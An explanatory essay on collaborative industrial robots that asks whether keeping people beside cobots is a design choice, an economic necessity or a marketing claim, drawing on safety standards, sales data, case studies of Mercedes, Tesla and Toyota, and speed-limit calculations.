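# Collaborative Robots and the Human Role: Design Choice, Economic Necessity or Marketing Claim

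## What collaborative robots are and what "human in the loop" means

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot that its maker sells as safe to use near people. Most cobots are light jointed arms with limited force and speed. Factories have used industrial robots since the 1960s, mostly behind fences, because a heavy arm on a fixed program will hit whatever stands in its path. Cobots can often work without a fence. Their makers say cobots work beside people instead of replacing them, and there are at least three ways to interpret that claim. Engineers may design these workplaces around what people do well. People may stay only where full automation, meaning production in which no person takes part in the normal cycle, would cost too much or fail too often. Or the partnership may be mainly a marketing claim. The word "cobot" does not help to choose among these explanations, because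 people have used it for two quite different machines.

### From a guided push to a self-powered arm

The first cobots came out of work by Northwestern University and General Motors in the 1990s. Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, described a device that was "physically passive". The person supplied all the force that moved the load, and the computer only guided it with "virtual surfaces", which are software-defined walls that the load cannot cross.

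The simplest version had a single wheel. A worker pushed it by a handle, a sensor read the direction of the push, and a small motor steered the wheel. The motor could not drive the wheel forward, so the device moved only when someone pushed it. In open space, the motor turned the wheel to follow the push, and the device moved freely, like a castor. At a virtual surface, the motor held the wheel parallel to the surface, so the device could only slide along it, however hard the worker pushed. A worker could use this to swing a heavy car door out of the car body without scratching the paint.

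The two inventors left out the drive for safety reasons. Colgate recalled in Northwestern Engineering's *Twenty Years Later, Cobots Co-Opt Assembly Lines* (2016) that they had considered powerful motors and judged them too dangerous, though later cobots did add limited force. Their reason for keeping the worker appears in a newsletter article from SPIE (1997), the optics and photonics society, which compared general assembly in a car plant with the body and paint shops. Assembly depends on touch and vision, and robots of the time could not do it reliably enough for the factory floor, so the operators remained critical. The designers made the person indispensable, but they started from something robots could not yet do, so design choice and economic necessity were already hard to separate in 1997.

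In *Cobots*, Peshkin and Colgate (1999) contrasted their invention with "autonomous industrial robots", which factories had to isolate from people. The name later came to cover lighter, gentler versions of those autonomous robots. The toolmaker Stanley Works eventually came to own the inventors' company, Cobotics. In 2008 the Danish firm Universal Robots sold its first arm, which had a motor in every joint and ran a stored program. By 2016, as Northwestern Engineering noted, "cobot" had become a generic term for all collaborative robots.

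A worker can still program many of these arms by guiding them through a movement by hand, a method the industry calls "lead-through teach". The arm records the path and then repeats it alone. Unlike the 1996 machine, which needed the worker's hand in every cycle, the newer arms need it only during set-up, and not at all if someone programs them from a tablet instead.

The industry's statistics reflect this change too. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' worldwide association, counts only machines that are "automatically controlled". *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains this as operating according to a task program, as opposed to manual operation, where a person controls the motion. The count excludes "robotic devices", such as remote-controlled manipulators, that use robot technology but don't meet the definition. By this definition, the original cobot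 would probably not qualify as an industrial robot. Every cobot that does qualify can run its program without anyone touching it, so whether it needs a person depends on the installation around it.

### One task at four levels

Installations vary widely in how closely the person and the robot work together. In a December 2020 position paper, the IFR describes a range from sharing a workspace without contact or coordinated timing to a robot that adjusts its motion to an individual worker as the worker moves. Engineers commonly divide this range into four levels. The job of closing a pump housing with six screws can illustrate all four.

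At the lowest level, coexistence, the arm works at its own bench without a fence. It takes a housing from a rack, drives the six screws and puts it down on the other side. A worker at the next bench fits seals to a different product. Their workspaces do not overlap, and neither waits for the other.

In sequential collaboration, the worker and the robot arm share a fixture but work on the part at different times. The worker sets the housing in the fixture, adds the gasket and cover, and steps back. The arm moves in, tightens the screws and withdraws. The worker then checks the result and removes the housing.

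In cooperation, the worker and the robot work on the same part at the same time instead of taking turns. While the arm tightens screws on one side of the housing, the worker threads a cable through the other side. The arm still follows a path fixed in advance, so if the worker nudges the housing a centimetre to the left, the screwdriver will miss the hole.

In responsive collaboration, the robot adjusts to that nudge. The worker holds the housing and tilts it to reach the cable, while cameras or force sensors track the movement and the arm changes the angle of its screwdriver to stay in line with the hole. This level comes closest to what most people would call working together, and it needs far more capable sensors and software than the other three.

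The IFR paper reports that its members find sequential work in a shared workspace the most common, often with the robot taking tedious or awkward tasks such as tightening screws. This is an impression gathered from robot suppliers several years ago, not the result of a factory survey. Still, suppliers have little reason to play down how closely their products work with people. A later update, IFR's *How robots work alongside humans*, acknowledges that many cobot installations require no direct interaction between human and robot, and that a conventional robot could be an alternative in those cases. It describes real-time response to changes in the surroundings as a future capability that new sensors, vision and artificial intelligence will allow, and it expects machine learning to widen what a cobot can do "while unattended".

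### Four ways to keep a person safe

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2016 supplement ISO/TS 15066 set out four methods for preventing injury when a person can reach the robot's arm. An installation can combine these methods.

With a monitored stop, the robot halts when a person enters its area and resumes once the person has left. In between, it stays under power while a safety system checks that it does not move. With hand guiding, the person moves the arm through a control device mounted on or near the tool, and the arm moves only while the person operates the device. Speed and separation monitoring uses scanners or cameras to measure the person's distance, slows the robot as the person approaches, and stops it before the two can touch. Power and force limiting allows contact, but the robot's construction and control keep the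 force and pressure below limits set for each part of the body. In practice, this also limits the arm's speed.

Hand guiding is the only one of these methods that cannot produce anything without a person, and it is the closest to the 1996 machine. Under a monitored stop or speed and separation monitoring, a person nearby reduces output, because the arm works fastest when the area is empty. With power and force limiting, the arm can keep the same pace whether a worker is beside it or nobody is in the building. All four methods determine whether a person can safely be near the arm, not whether the work requires one, and the term "collaborative" tends to blur that distinction.

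### Why the standard dropped "collaborative robot"

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers its integration into a complete system for a specific application (ISO, 2025). The new edition also adds requirements for robots in collaborative applications, which ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists among the main changes. Much of that material was previously in ISO/TS 15066.

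Packaging News' *What's in a name* quotes a passage from Part 2 which stresses that "the term 'collaborative robot' is not used in this document" and that only an application can be collaborative. A collaborative application, in this sense, is a particular installation in which a person and a robot share a workspace. A person and a robot working at separate benches would not obviously count, with or without a fence between them.

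In *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, published in ELE Times, the chipmaker Analog Devices relays the ISO working group's advice to avoid the word "cobot" because there is no such thing. Any robot can work in a collaborative application if it has the right external equipment. For example, a large conventional arm with laser scanners around it can stop in time for a person who walks up to it.

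A force-limited arm can still injure someone if it is holding a screwdriver with a bare bit or a sheet of metal with a sharp edge, because contact that would otherwise be a harmless bump can cause a wound. The arm's manufacturer cannot know what the arm will hold, so it cannot vouch for the safety of the whole installation. That responsibility belongs to whoever designs the installation, often an integrator, a firm that builds complete robot workstations for customers.

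The American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, makes the same change, and Manufacturing Dive expects it to affect how companies design, certify and market these machines. Marketing has not fully caught up, and in its update the IFR still tells buyers that cobots "most often require no additional safety measures" on the factory floor. That may well be right for a slow arm that stacks cardboard boxes, but as a general claim it leaves out the tool, the workpiece and the layout, which the standards committee wanted people to consider.

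The new wording improves only the safety vocabulary. An installation can meet every requirement for a collaborative application and still give the person in it no task that matters to the process.

### How many cobots there are

Statisticians still count machines, unlike the standards writers. The IFR infographic *Collaborative Robots* separates robots designed for collaborative use from traditional robots with added scanners or force sensors. Sales figures for cobots are based on the arm's design, so they include arms that work alone and exclude conventional robots that share a space with people.

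The federation released its newest report, World Robotics 2026, on 24 September 2026. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and the number in operation reached 5 million. The announcement gives no separate figure for cobots. The latest IFR-based cobot count is for 2024, which Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs* puts at more than 64,500, up 13% in a year. That is 11.9% of the 542,076 robot installations Müller counts for 2024. For 2023 the IFR gave 10.5% of 541,302, or roughly 56,800 cobots, which is consistent with the reported growth. Total installations hardly changed between those two years, so installations of all other robots fell slightly while those of cobots rose.

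The market research firm Interact Analysis estimates that about 57,000 cobots shipped in 2025, up 14.5% from 2024, according to Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*. That would put 2024 shipments just under 50,000, some 15,000 below the IFR-based number. The two sources evidently don't count the same machines, so the gap between the IFR-based number for 2024 and Interact's estimate for 2025 shouldn't be read as a decline. If the IFR's wider count also grew by 14.5%, it would reach around 74,000 in 2025. If cobots kept their 11.9% share instead, it would be a little over 71,000. A reasonable but rough guess for 2025 is therefore somewhere in the low seventy thousands.

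The trade association A3 counted 7,212 cobots ordered in North America in 2025, worth $241 million, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025 as General Industries Drive Broader Automation* (2026). Cobots made up 19.6% of the robots ordered but only 10.7% of the money, an average of about $33,000 for a cobot and about $68,000 for any other robot. Cobot orders are growing faster than the rest of the market and reached 28.6% of orders in the last quarter of the year. These figures don't measure what the people working next to cobots do.

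### Partner, attendant, overseer

"Human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting that keeps a process going. A person is in the loop when the process cannot proceed without their action or decision, not merely when they are near the robot. A simple test is to ask what would stop if the person left, and how soon.

People who work with cobots can fill three roles, and one worker may move between them during a shift. A partner shares the task with the robot. An attendant loads the robot, starts it and clears its faults. An overseer watches the robot and has the knowledge and authority to intervene.

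The pump housing example shows why the level of collaboration does not determine the worker's role. In the sequential version, the worker is a partner who does part of the assembly by laying in the gasket and fitting the cover. If the housings arrive with gasket and cover already on, the worker only drops each one into the fixture, presses start, waits, and takes it out again. Person and robot still share a workspace and take turns, so the level of collaboration is the same and the safety equipment may be too, but the worker is now an attendant. Both workers are in the loop, since the arm has nothing to tighten without them. However, only the partner contributes something to the assembly that the arm does not, and a conveyor with a positioning stop could do most of what the attendant does.

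An attendant can also be only very loosely in the loop. If an arm takes housings from a rack of forty and spends one minute on each, it will run for forty minutes after its attendant leaves the room.

A person overseeing a robot arm must know how its work can go wrong, be able to notice when it does, and have permission to stop the arm and hold back the batch. For example, a screw that enters its thread at an angle can jam and reach the target tightness before it is fully seated, so the arm may log a good result for a bad joint. Someone who stands by with an emergency button, but has neither the training to recognise this fault nor the authority to interrupt production, is not an overseer in this sense. Even an overseer is in the loop only if the arm waits for approval before continuing. If the arm continues until somebody steps in, production needs no decision from anyone as long as nothing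 appears to be wrong.

The remaining worker, at the next bench, fits seals to another product. The arm may slow down whenever this worker leans towards it, and a photograph of the two could be used in a sales brochure. But the worker takes no part in the screw-driving, never loads the arm or clears its jams, and has no training in what it does. If the worker goes home, the arm keeps working through the housings at the same rate, or slightly faster because it no longer has to slow down.

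## The view that people are kept in the process by design

Some engineers and robot suppliers argue that factories should deliberately keep people beside robots because the two are good at different things. Automation World's *Quick Take* (2026), a trade-magazine column about mobile robots that carry goods around a site, argues that robots cannot replace people one for one because "their skill sets don't overlap". It says robots should do the repeatable work, such as moving pallets, and people should handle odd cases, judgment calls and improvements to the process. It also argues that a company that removes its people entirely ends up with a system that cannot cope with the day-to-day changes at most sites.

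In *Collaborative robots*, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics (2026) also argues that automation used to mean designing people out of a process, whereas collaborative robotics "designs machines into spaces that stay human". In car plants, for example, cobots hold interior parts in position while operators do the fine alignment. STMicroelectronics has an interest in this argument because it sells components for cobots, but the argument may still be right.

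### Dividing a task by strength

People adapt without instructions, as when a worker notices that a part is slightly bent and changes grip. A robot arm can repeat one movement thousands of times with the same force and never tire. Most factory tasks require both adaptation and repetition, so a company should get more done by giving each part of a task to the worker or the robot, whichever does it better, than by giving the whole task to either.

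Suppose a worker assembling the pump housing needs 30 seconds to fit the gasket and cover and 50 seconds to drive the six screws. A robot arm needs 100 seconds for the gasket and cover, because the gasket is floppy and hard to grip, but only 30 seconds for the screws. Two workers who each build whole housings finish one every 40 seconds between them, and two arms finish one every 65 seconds. If a worker fits the gasket and cover on one housing while an arm drives the screws on the previous one, the pair finishes one every 30 seconds.

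These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how long the handover takes. If the worker and the arm lose ten seconds in each cycle waiting for each other, the pair takes 40 seconds per housing and does no better than two workers. So dividing a task by strengths should beat the alternatives only when the strengths differ a lot and the handover is quick. Finding out whether real pairs meet those conditions requires measurement.

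### Fitts's list and its expiry date

The idea of comparing people and machines ability by ability goes back to a report on air traffic control. Ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, wrote it to help American officials plan research for a future control system. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listed six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day:

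- detecting small amounts of light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts
- reasoning inductively, from many examples to a principle
- exercising judgment

They listed five in which machines appeared to surpass people:

- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
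- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once

The usual objection to the list is that it describes abilities at one moment, while machines keep improving. Fitts and colleagues acknowledged this by comparing people with "present-day machines" and warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Their example of human pattern perception was recognising your own car in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, which no instrument in 1951 could match. They also wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively. Machine learning now does a version of both pattern perception and inductive reasoning, and STMicroelectronics reports that new cobot models increasingly come with AI vision.

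In the pump housing example, suppose a better camera and gripper cut the arm's time for the gasket and cover from 100 seconds to 30. Two arms would then finish a housing every 30 seconds, as fast as the worker and the arm together, and the company would choose between them on price. The worker could still speed up production even if the arm were faster at both jobs. An arm that needed 25 seconds for the gasket and cover and 20 for the screws would finish a housing every 45 seconds alone and every 30 seconds with the worker's help. But a second arm would bring that down to 22.5 seconds, so the company would keep the worker only if a second arm cost too much.

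A defender of the list can reasonably answer that engineers should redo the comparison whenever machines change. This still leaves people with the tasks machines cannot yet do well, and those tasks may become fewer. The comparison itself may contribute to this, because an engineer has to describe a task exactly to compare how well a person and a machine do it, and an exact description is a large part of what someone needs to automate the task.

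Fitts and colleagues thought that dividing work between people and machines should depend on more than ability. For any fixed sum of money, they wrote, there is probably one combination of people and machines that gives the greatest efficiency, and they left the economics of finding it to others. They also recommended that human tasks be active and intrinsically interesting, partly because people who only watch machines become bored and inattentive. A designer who followed the whole report would therefore not just give people the tasks left over after automation. This advice receives much less attention than the list, but it is closer to what supporters of human-centred factories now ask for.

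### The ethical argument

Supporters of the design view also say that cobots can improve work for people. The arm takes over the lifting that strains the back and the repetitive tasks that dull the mind, and the worker keeps the rest of the job.

Knowing what makes a job good helps in judging that claim. In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the political philosophers Gheaus and Herzog name four things that people value in work besides pay. Excellence means developing skills and accomplishing something with them. Social contribution means doing something useful for society. Community is the experience of doing things together with others on relatively free and equal terms. Social recognition is the respect of friends, acquaintances and even strangers, as Gheaus explains in Justice Everywhere's *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*.

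Gheaus and Herzog treat these goods as a matter of justice because most people have to work and have little time to find them elsewhere. They make three claims, each more controversial than the last. Everyone should be able to avoid the worst harms of work, such as damage to their health or their ability to have a family life. The labour market should not prevent people from achieving the four goods, either in their jobs or outside them. And the way a society distributes opportunities for these goods can be just or unjust.

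Relieving strain and monotony removes harms but does not automatically supply any of the four goods. A worker who no longer lifts castings might use the time to learn to program the arm, and so gain in excellence. But if the arm has replaced a colleague at the next bench, the worker has lost some community, because nobody can have a free and equal relationship with a robot arm. The Australian Cobotics Centre (2025) adds that workers may feel less control over their surroundings, worry about their jobs, or find that the robot's safety sensors collect data about them that others could use without their consent.

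The ethical argument can also conflict with the argument from efficiency. Gheaus and Herzog cite research linking job satisfaction and motivation to varied skills, feedback and the chance to complete a whole task. In the pump housing example, a worker who used to build a whole housing in 80 seconds now fits a gasket and cover every 30 seconds and no longer completes a housing. Output has gone up, but the job has become more monotonous. The company could also give this worker the testing and programming, but the extra duties would slow the pair down unless somebody else took over part of the fitting.

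*Good Work*, a later reply to Gheaus and Herzog, argues that they underrate how much people need to care about contributing to others' lives. It claims that most people want self-realisation at work only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, a lighter and more skilled job might still feel empty to someone who sees no point in the product.

A more basic limit of the ethical argument is that it gives companies good reasons to improve the jobs they keep, but weaker reasons to keep any particular job. If a task is entirely dull and wearing, automating all of it removes a harm, and the person who did it may find better work elsewhere. The case for keeping people is much stronger where the task already involves skill and contact with other people, or where those who would lose the work have no good alternative.

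### What Industry 5.0 asks of manufacturers

In January 2021 the European Commission's research department published a policy paper on "Industry 5.0". The name refers back to Industry 4.0, the effort to make factories more productive by connecting their machines, data and software. The Commission wanted industry to also become human-centric, sustainable and resilient. In its view, human-centric manufacturers should begin with workers' needs and adapt the technology to them, instead of expecting workers to keep adapting to new technology. It also wanted manufacturers to involve workers in designing and introducing robots and AI, and to respect their privacy, autonomy and dignity.

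Industry 5.0 is a policy framework, not a law, so a manufacturer can automate its last assembly job without breaching it. The Commission has promoted the framework largely through research funding, and suppliers still cite it. STMicroelectronics, for example, describes the premise of Industry 5.0 as human judgment combined with machine precision. The framework shows that the Commission wants companies to keep people at the centre of production, but not that companies do so.

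The Commission did not invent the term. The Australian Cobotics Centre credits it to Michael Rada, who proposed it in 2015, and explains its purpose in more commercial terms, saying that customers increasingly wanted personalised goods that many people thought Industry 4.0 could not supply, so manufacturers would need people and advanced machines to work together. In this version, people return to the process because automation has fallen short, a reason that is hard to distinguish from economic necessity.

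### A test for a deliberate choice

A company can describe almost any arrangement as deliberate after the fact, so the claim that it keeps people in the process by design needs a test. Keeping them is a choice only if the company could have automated the task at an acceptable cost and chose not to.

"Could have" means that a machine existed that did this task, on this product, at the required speed and quality. "Acceptable" is vaguer, but a fair standard is what the company normally pays for comparable equipment, even if that is not the cheapest option. A company that could afford the machine but kept its workers because it expected them to come up with valuable improvements has made a choice, even if it hopes to profit from it. The test only separates choice from necessity, so the motive does not have to be generous.

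Outsiders cannot apply this test to most factories, because companies rarely publish the automation proposals they reject. Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Toyota are exceptions. They each moved some work from machines back to people and publicly explained why.

### Mercedes-Benz and Tesla: robots that could not keep up

In February 2016 Markus Schaefer, then head of production at Mercedes-Benz, said the company was giving people a larger part in its assembly lines because robots could not cope with the number of variants in its cars. Business Standard's *Mercedes boots robots from the production line*, a Bloomberg report from the Sindelfingen plant in Germany, describes a range with so many options that customers could choose among four types of tyre valve cap. A skilled crew could switch a line to a new pattern in a weekend, while reprogramming and rearranging robots had halted production for weeks.

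The report's most specific example is the head-up display of the new E-Class, which projects speed and directions onto the windscreen. Two permanently installed robots had aligned the display. Mercedes planned to replace them with either one movable, lightweight robot or a worker. The company evidently thought that either could do the job, which counts against the claim that the skills of robots and people don't overlap. Schaefer also expected robots to remain, but to be smaller and work alongside people without fences. Mercedes called equipping workers with many such machines "robot farming".

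By this test, Mercedes did not deliberately choose to keep people. Schaefer said its robots could not handle the variety without long and expensive stoppages, and that the company was saving money by employing more people. At the same time, it was trying to cut the hours needed to build a car from 61 in 2005 to 30. This does not make the decision bad for workers, but the reason for it would disappear if robots became quick to reprogram. Mercedes has kept looking for such robots. In March 2024 it agreed with the Texas company Apptronik to try out a humanoid robot, Apollo, on jobs such as carrying parts to assembly workers.

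Tesla reversed course more dramatically two years later. It had automated much of the production of its Model 3 car and was missing its targets by a wide margin. In April 2018 chief executive Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and said that humans were underrated (Korosec, 2018). In June he told shareholders that one of the biggest mistakes had been trying to automate things that are "super easy for a person to do" but very hard for a robot (Fortune, 2018).

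A remark on Tesla's earnings call in May 2018 sounds like Fitts's list. According to Tesla's transcript, *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), some tasks suit manual work, others suit automation, and "the two should not be confused". The same speaker stressed that the vast majority of the production system was automated.

Tesla's (2018) first-quarter letter to shareholders is more revealing. The company had introduced manual or semi-automated work on portions of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly. It had "temporarily dialed back automation" there while it worked towards returning to full automation. It expected the extra labour to hold down its profit margin on the Model 3 in the medium term, and said it was as committed to its automation strategy as ever.

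Tesla therefore fails the test by its own description. It tried to automate these tasks, could not make the machines work fast enough, and used people until it could. The letter describes this plan better than Musk's more memorable phrase about underrated humans. Since 2021 Tesla has also been developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, which it intends to use in its own factories.

### Toyota: handwork as a way to learn

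Toyota is the best case for the design view, because it replaced working automation with people. The Japan Times (2014) reported that workers had taken over from robots at the company's oldest plant and were hammering glowing metal into crankshafts. Toyota wanted them to develop new skills and find ways to improve the production lines. Mitsuru Kawai, who had worked at Toyota for half a century, led the effort at the request of the company's president, Akio Toyoda.

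According to a fuller version of the same Bloomberg report in the NZ Herald, Toyota had introduced about 100 workspaces for intensive manual work across its Japanese factories in three years. Workers there learned to make parts from scratch, and the company used what they learned to reprogram its machines. At the Honsha plant's forging division, experience with handmade crankshafts helped Toyota cut material waste by about 10% and shorten the production line by 96%. These are the company's own results, and the report does not separate the effect of the handwork from other changes.

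Toyota did not want its workers to be only attendants. Jeff Liker, who has written several books on the company, contrasted them with workers at almost every other company, whose job is to feed parts into a machine and call for help when it breaks down. Kawai argued that people need knowledge and skill to teach a machine, and Takahiro Fujimoto, a manufacturing researcher at the University of Tokyo, added that fully automated machines "don't evolve on their own".

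The Honsha forging line passes the test because Toyota normally automated this process, could evidently afford to, and chose to have people do it by hand. But the line was a small part of Toyota's production. At its Motomachi plant, 760 robots took part in 96% of the production process. Kawai also said that Toyota would be willing to install a flawless technology if one ever appeared.

Four years later, as an executive vice president, Kawai (2018) described the sequence more openly in *Monozukuri Supporting Toyota's Competitiveness*. Workers first establish a process entirely by hand and keep improving it. Engineers then build the resulting skill into simple, compact and inexpensive machines. In one example, Toyota transferred a craftsman's way of spraying paint to a robot, which then made fewer turning movements at the ends of each pass. Toyota therefore includes handwork in its factories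 by design, partly to improve the automation that may later replace it.

In January 2025, a line that joins pistons to connecting rods at Toyota's Kamigo engine plant went from three operators to none, according to *How Automation, Digitalization & Diversity Drive the Kamigo Plant's Evolution* (2025) in Toyota Times, the company's own magazine. A team leader there said that years of assembling the parts by hand had helped with the automation. The robot tilts a part slightly as it picks it up, as a person would. Toyota had begun putting robots on this line in 2008 but returned to manual work because its new plants abroad lacked skilled maintenance staff. People therefore stayed on the line out of necessity until Toyota could run it without them.

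Toyota cites a shortage of workers as a reason to continue automating, since birth rates are falling and young people avoid factory jobs. As of early 2025, no other line at Kamigo was fully automated, and the plant still relied on experienced people to find the causes of faults. In one case, a sudden rise in a machine's power use led them to a loose nut.

Toyota's plans have since become much larger. *400.000 neue Roboter* (Ciupek, 2026) reports that the company intends to introduce 400,000 robots of its own design, including a humanoid called Eley. The humanoids are due to enter its plants worldwide from 2028, according to *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028* (Youd, 2026). In November 2026, *Toyota launches robotics unit, leveraging factory data* (Chiang, 2026) described a new division that will use data from Toyota's factories to develop robots for sale.

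*Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* (Blake, 2026) reports that workers will teach the robot Eley their craft by guiding it through tasks. At a demonstration in September, it folded T-shirts almost perfectly after about 1,500 training attempts over two weeks. Executive vice president Hiroki Nakajima says the goal is for people and robots to coexist, but Toyota has not disclosed which jobs it will leave to people.

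## The view that people remain only where automation is impractical or too costly

On a second view of cobots, people do whatever parts of a factory job machines have not yet taken over. On this view, the gasket-fitting job in the pump housing example exists because grippers handle floppy parts badly, not because anyone designed it around human talents, and it will go when grippers improve. Toyota could hardly know yet which jobs it will leave to people, because that depends on what its robots still get wrong in 2028.

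Some engineers who work on collaboration describe it in much the same way. *Flexible sensor concept and an integrated collision sensing for efficient human-robot collaboration*, a paper on sensors that would let large robots work near people, discusses taking apart products such as cars and batteries. Fully automating that work would require a great deal of data to train AI. The paper proposes an "intermediate solution" of constant collaboration, in which people work with robots partly to supply the data that will let the robots work without them.

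### Why full automation may be the better aim

A week has 168 hours, and a worker on a single shift is present for about 40 of them. An arm that needs a person in every cycle stops when that worker goes home, unless the company staffs nights and weekends, which is difficult and hard on the workers. An arm that runs without a person can operate about four times as long for the same purchase price. It also drives screws the same way all night, and it tends to fail in the same way each time, which helps engineers find the cause.

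In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report on "dark factories" for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 武 and 洪 (2026) quote a workshop manager at a machine-tool maker in Shenyang who credits an automated line with a 50% rise in productivity. Previously, each worker there looked after at most two machines and had to load them by hand. Where workers are scarce, as Toyota says they are in Japan, a company that reserves a job for a person may be unable to fill it.

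Safety is another reason to remove people from the work. A cobot limits the harm of a collision, but keeping people away from the machine prevents them from colliding with it. At a steelworks in Liuzhou, robots have taken over heavy work and workers have moved out of the heat, according to *ロボットが重労働を担い、作業員を高温環境から解放 AIにより変貌する工場* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online. It would be odd to object to this change because it made the mill less collaborative.

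### How fast an arm may hit a person

A robot also moves more slowly when it shares a space with people, and the safety rules let us calculate how much more slowly. Under power and force limiting, the limits for each part of the body are based largely on a University of Mainz study that measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults, so they are stricter than limits based on injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the permitted speed step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

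The collision can be modelled as two masses with a spring between them. The arm has an effective mass m(robot) and approaches at speed v. The body part has an effective mass m(person) and is at rest, and its soft tissue acts as a spring of stiffness k. On contact the spring compresses, the arm slows and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the spring is most compressed and the force on the person is greatest.

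Momentum stays the same throughout, so the shared speed is v × m(robot) / (m(robot) + m(person)). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that speed from the energy the arm started with leaves ½μv², where

1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

The quantity μ, called the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy has gone into the spring, and a spring under a force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two equal and solving for speed gives

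v = F/√(μk)

Here F is the largest force, in newtons, that the standard allows on that part of the body, k is in newtons per metre, μ in kilograms and v in metres per second.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the standard's values. The chest has a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. The hand has the same force limit, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The standard doubles the force limit to 280 N for contact lasting less than half a second, except on the face, skull or forehead. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged.

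The standard calculates m(robot) as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of its payload. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the mass of a Universal Robots UR10e's moving parts as about 30 kg, so m(robot) is about 15 kg without a payload.

- For a brief blow to the chest, μ is 10.9 kg and v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or 0.54 m/s.
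- For a brief blow to a free hand, μ is 0.577 kg and v = 280/√(0.577 × 75,000), or 1.35 m/s.

The hand has the higher permitted speed, although it is stiffer, because it is light and the arm knocks it aside. If the hand is resting on the pump housing when the screwdriver comes down, it is trapped and cannot recoil. It then behaves like an infinitely heavy hand, so the reduced mass μ rises to the arm's full 15 kg, and the lower limit for sustained force applies. The permitted speed is then 140/√(15 × 75,000), or 0.13 m/s. The least restrictive safety setting on the same arm allows the tool to move at 5 m/s.

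These figures cover only force. Pressure has separate limits, and a bare screwdriver bit concentrates the force on a very small area, so the arm would have to move even more slowly.

If the arm in the pump housing example travels three metres per housing at 1 m/s and spends the other 27 seconds of its cycle driving screws, slowing it to 0.13 m/s raises the travel time from 3 seconds to 23 and the cycle from 30 seconds to 50. The worker and arm then finish a housing every 50 seconds, whereas two workers without a robot took 40. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, report that installers often apply the lowest permitted speed across the whole workspace, although a careful designer would slow the arm only where it could trap a hand.

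Some of this slowness may be unnecessary. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions and found that in some cases an arm could move at up to four times the calculated speed and still meet the force limits. They also calculated that a soft cover on the UR10e would raise the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. Zanella and colleagues compared a system that identifies which part of the body is at risk with one that always uses the limit for a trapped face. The first could move more than ten times as fast near a worker's arm or torso, but it needs reliable tracking of people, which most factories lack.

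The error can also go the other way. The standard's method lowers the force limit for a trapped hand but still assumes that the hand can recoil, which would give a speed of 0.67 m/s for the UR10e instead of 0.13 m/s. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the method may underestimate the risk when the hand is trapped. The speed penalty is real, but its size depends heavily on the installation, and the safest way to determine it is to measure collisions on site.

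### How far away a person must stay

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must be able to stop before a person reaches it. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green zone, slows down when the person enters a yellow zone and stops when the person enters a red zone.

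Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, list the distances that are added together to set the size of the zones: how far the person can walk before the robot stops, how far the robot moves before it reacts, how far it moves while braking, how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored field before the sensor detects it, and two allowances for error in locating the person and the robot.

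*Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a robot reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds. The standard assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s, so the person covers 0.85 metres in those 0.53 seconds. If the arm is moving towards the person at 1 m/s, it travels 0.10 metres before it reacts and about 0.22 metres as it brakes steadily. The total is roughly 1.2 metres, before any allowance for the sensors. Nearly three quarters of that distance comes from the person's walking, which an engineer can reduce only by making the robot stop sooner.

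A worker fitting a gasket in a shared fixture stands well inside 1.2 metres, so the arm stays idle throughout the worker's turn. It may also stop at other times, because monitored zones can extend into walkways and the usual sensors cannot tell a driverless cart from a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues also point out that operators talk to coworkers, take breaks and blow their noses, and that the robot loses time whenever someone leaves and re-enters the zone. They describe collaborative applications as often much less efficient than robots working without people.

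Better sensing recovers some of the time lost to safety limits. Bricher and Müller used cameras and deep learning to recognise separate parts of the body, so that a robot arm slowed only as much as the nearest body part required. On a screwdriving task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. This was a small feasibility study, and nobody has certified the system for factory use.

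### Why output pushes people out of reach

Separation monitoring reduces output only when somebody is close to the robot, but force limiting usually reduces it all the time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most versions of force limiting assume contact is always possible, so they restrict the robot even when the person is far away. A company that wants more output can avoid both losses by moving the person away from the robot.

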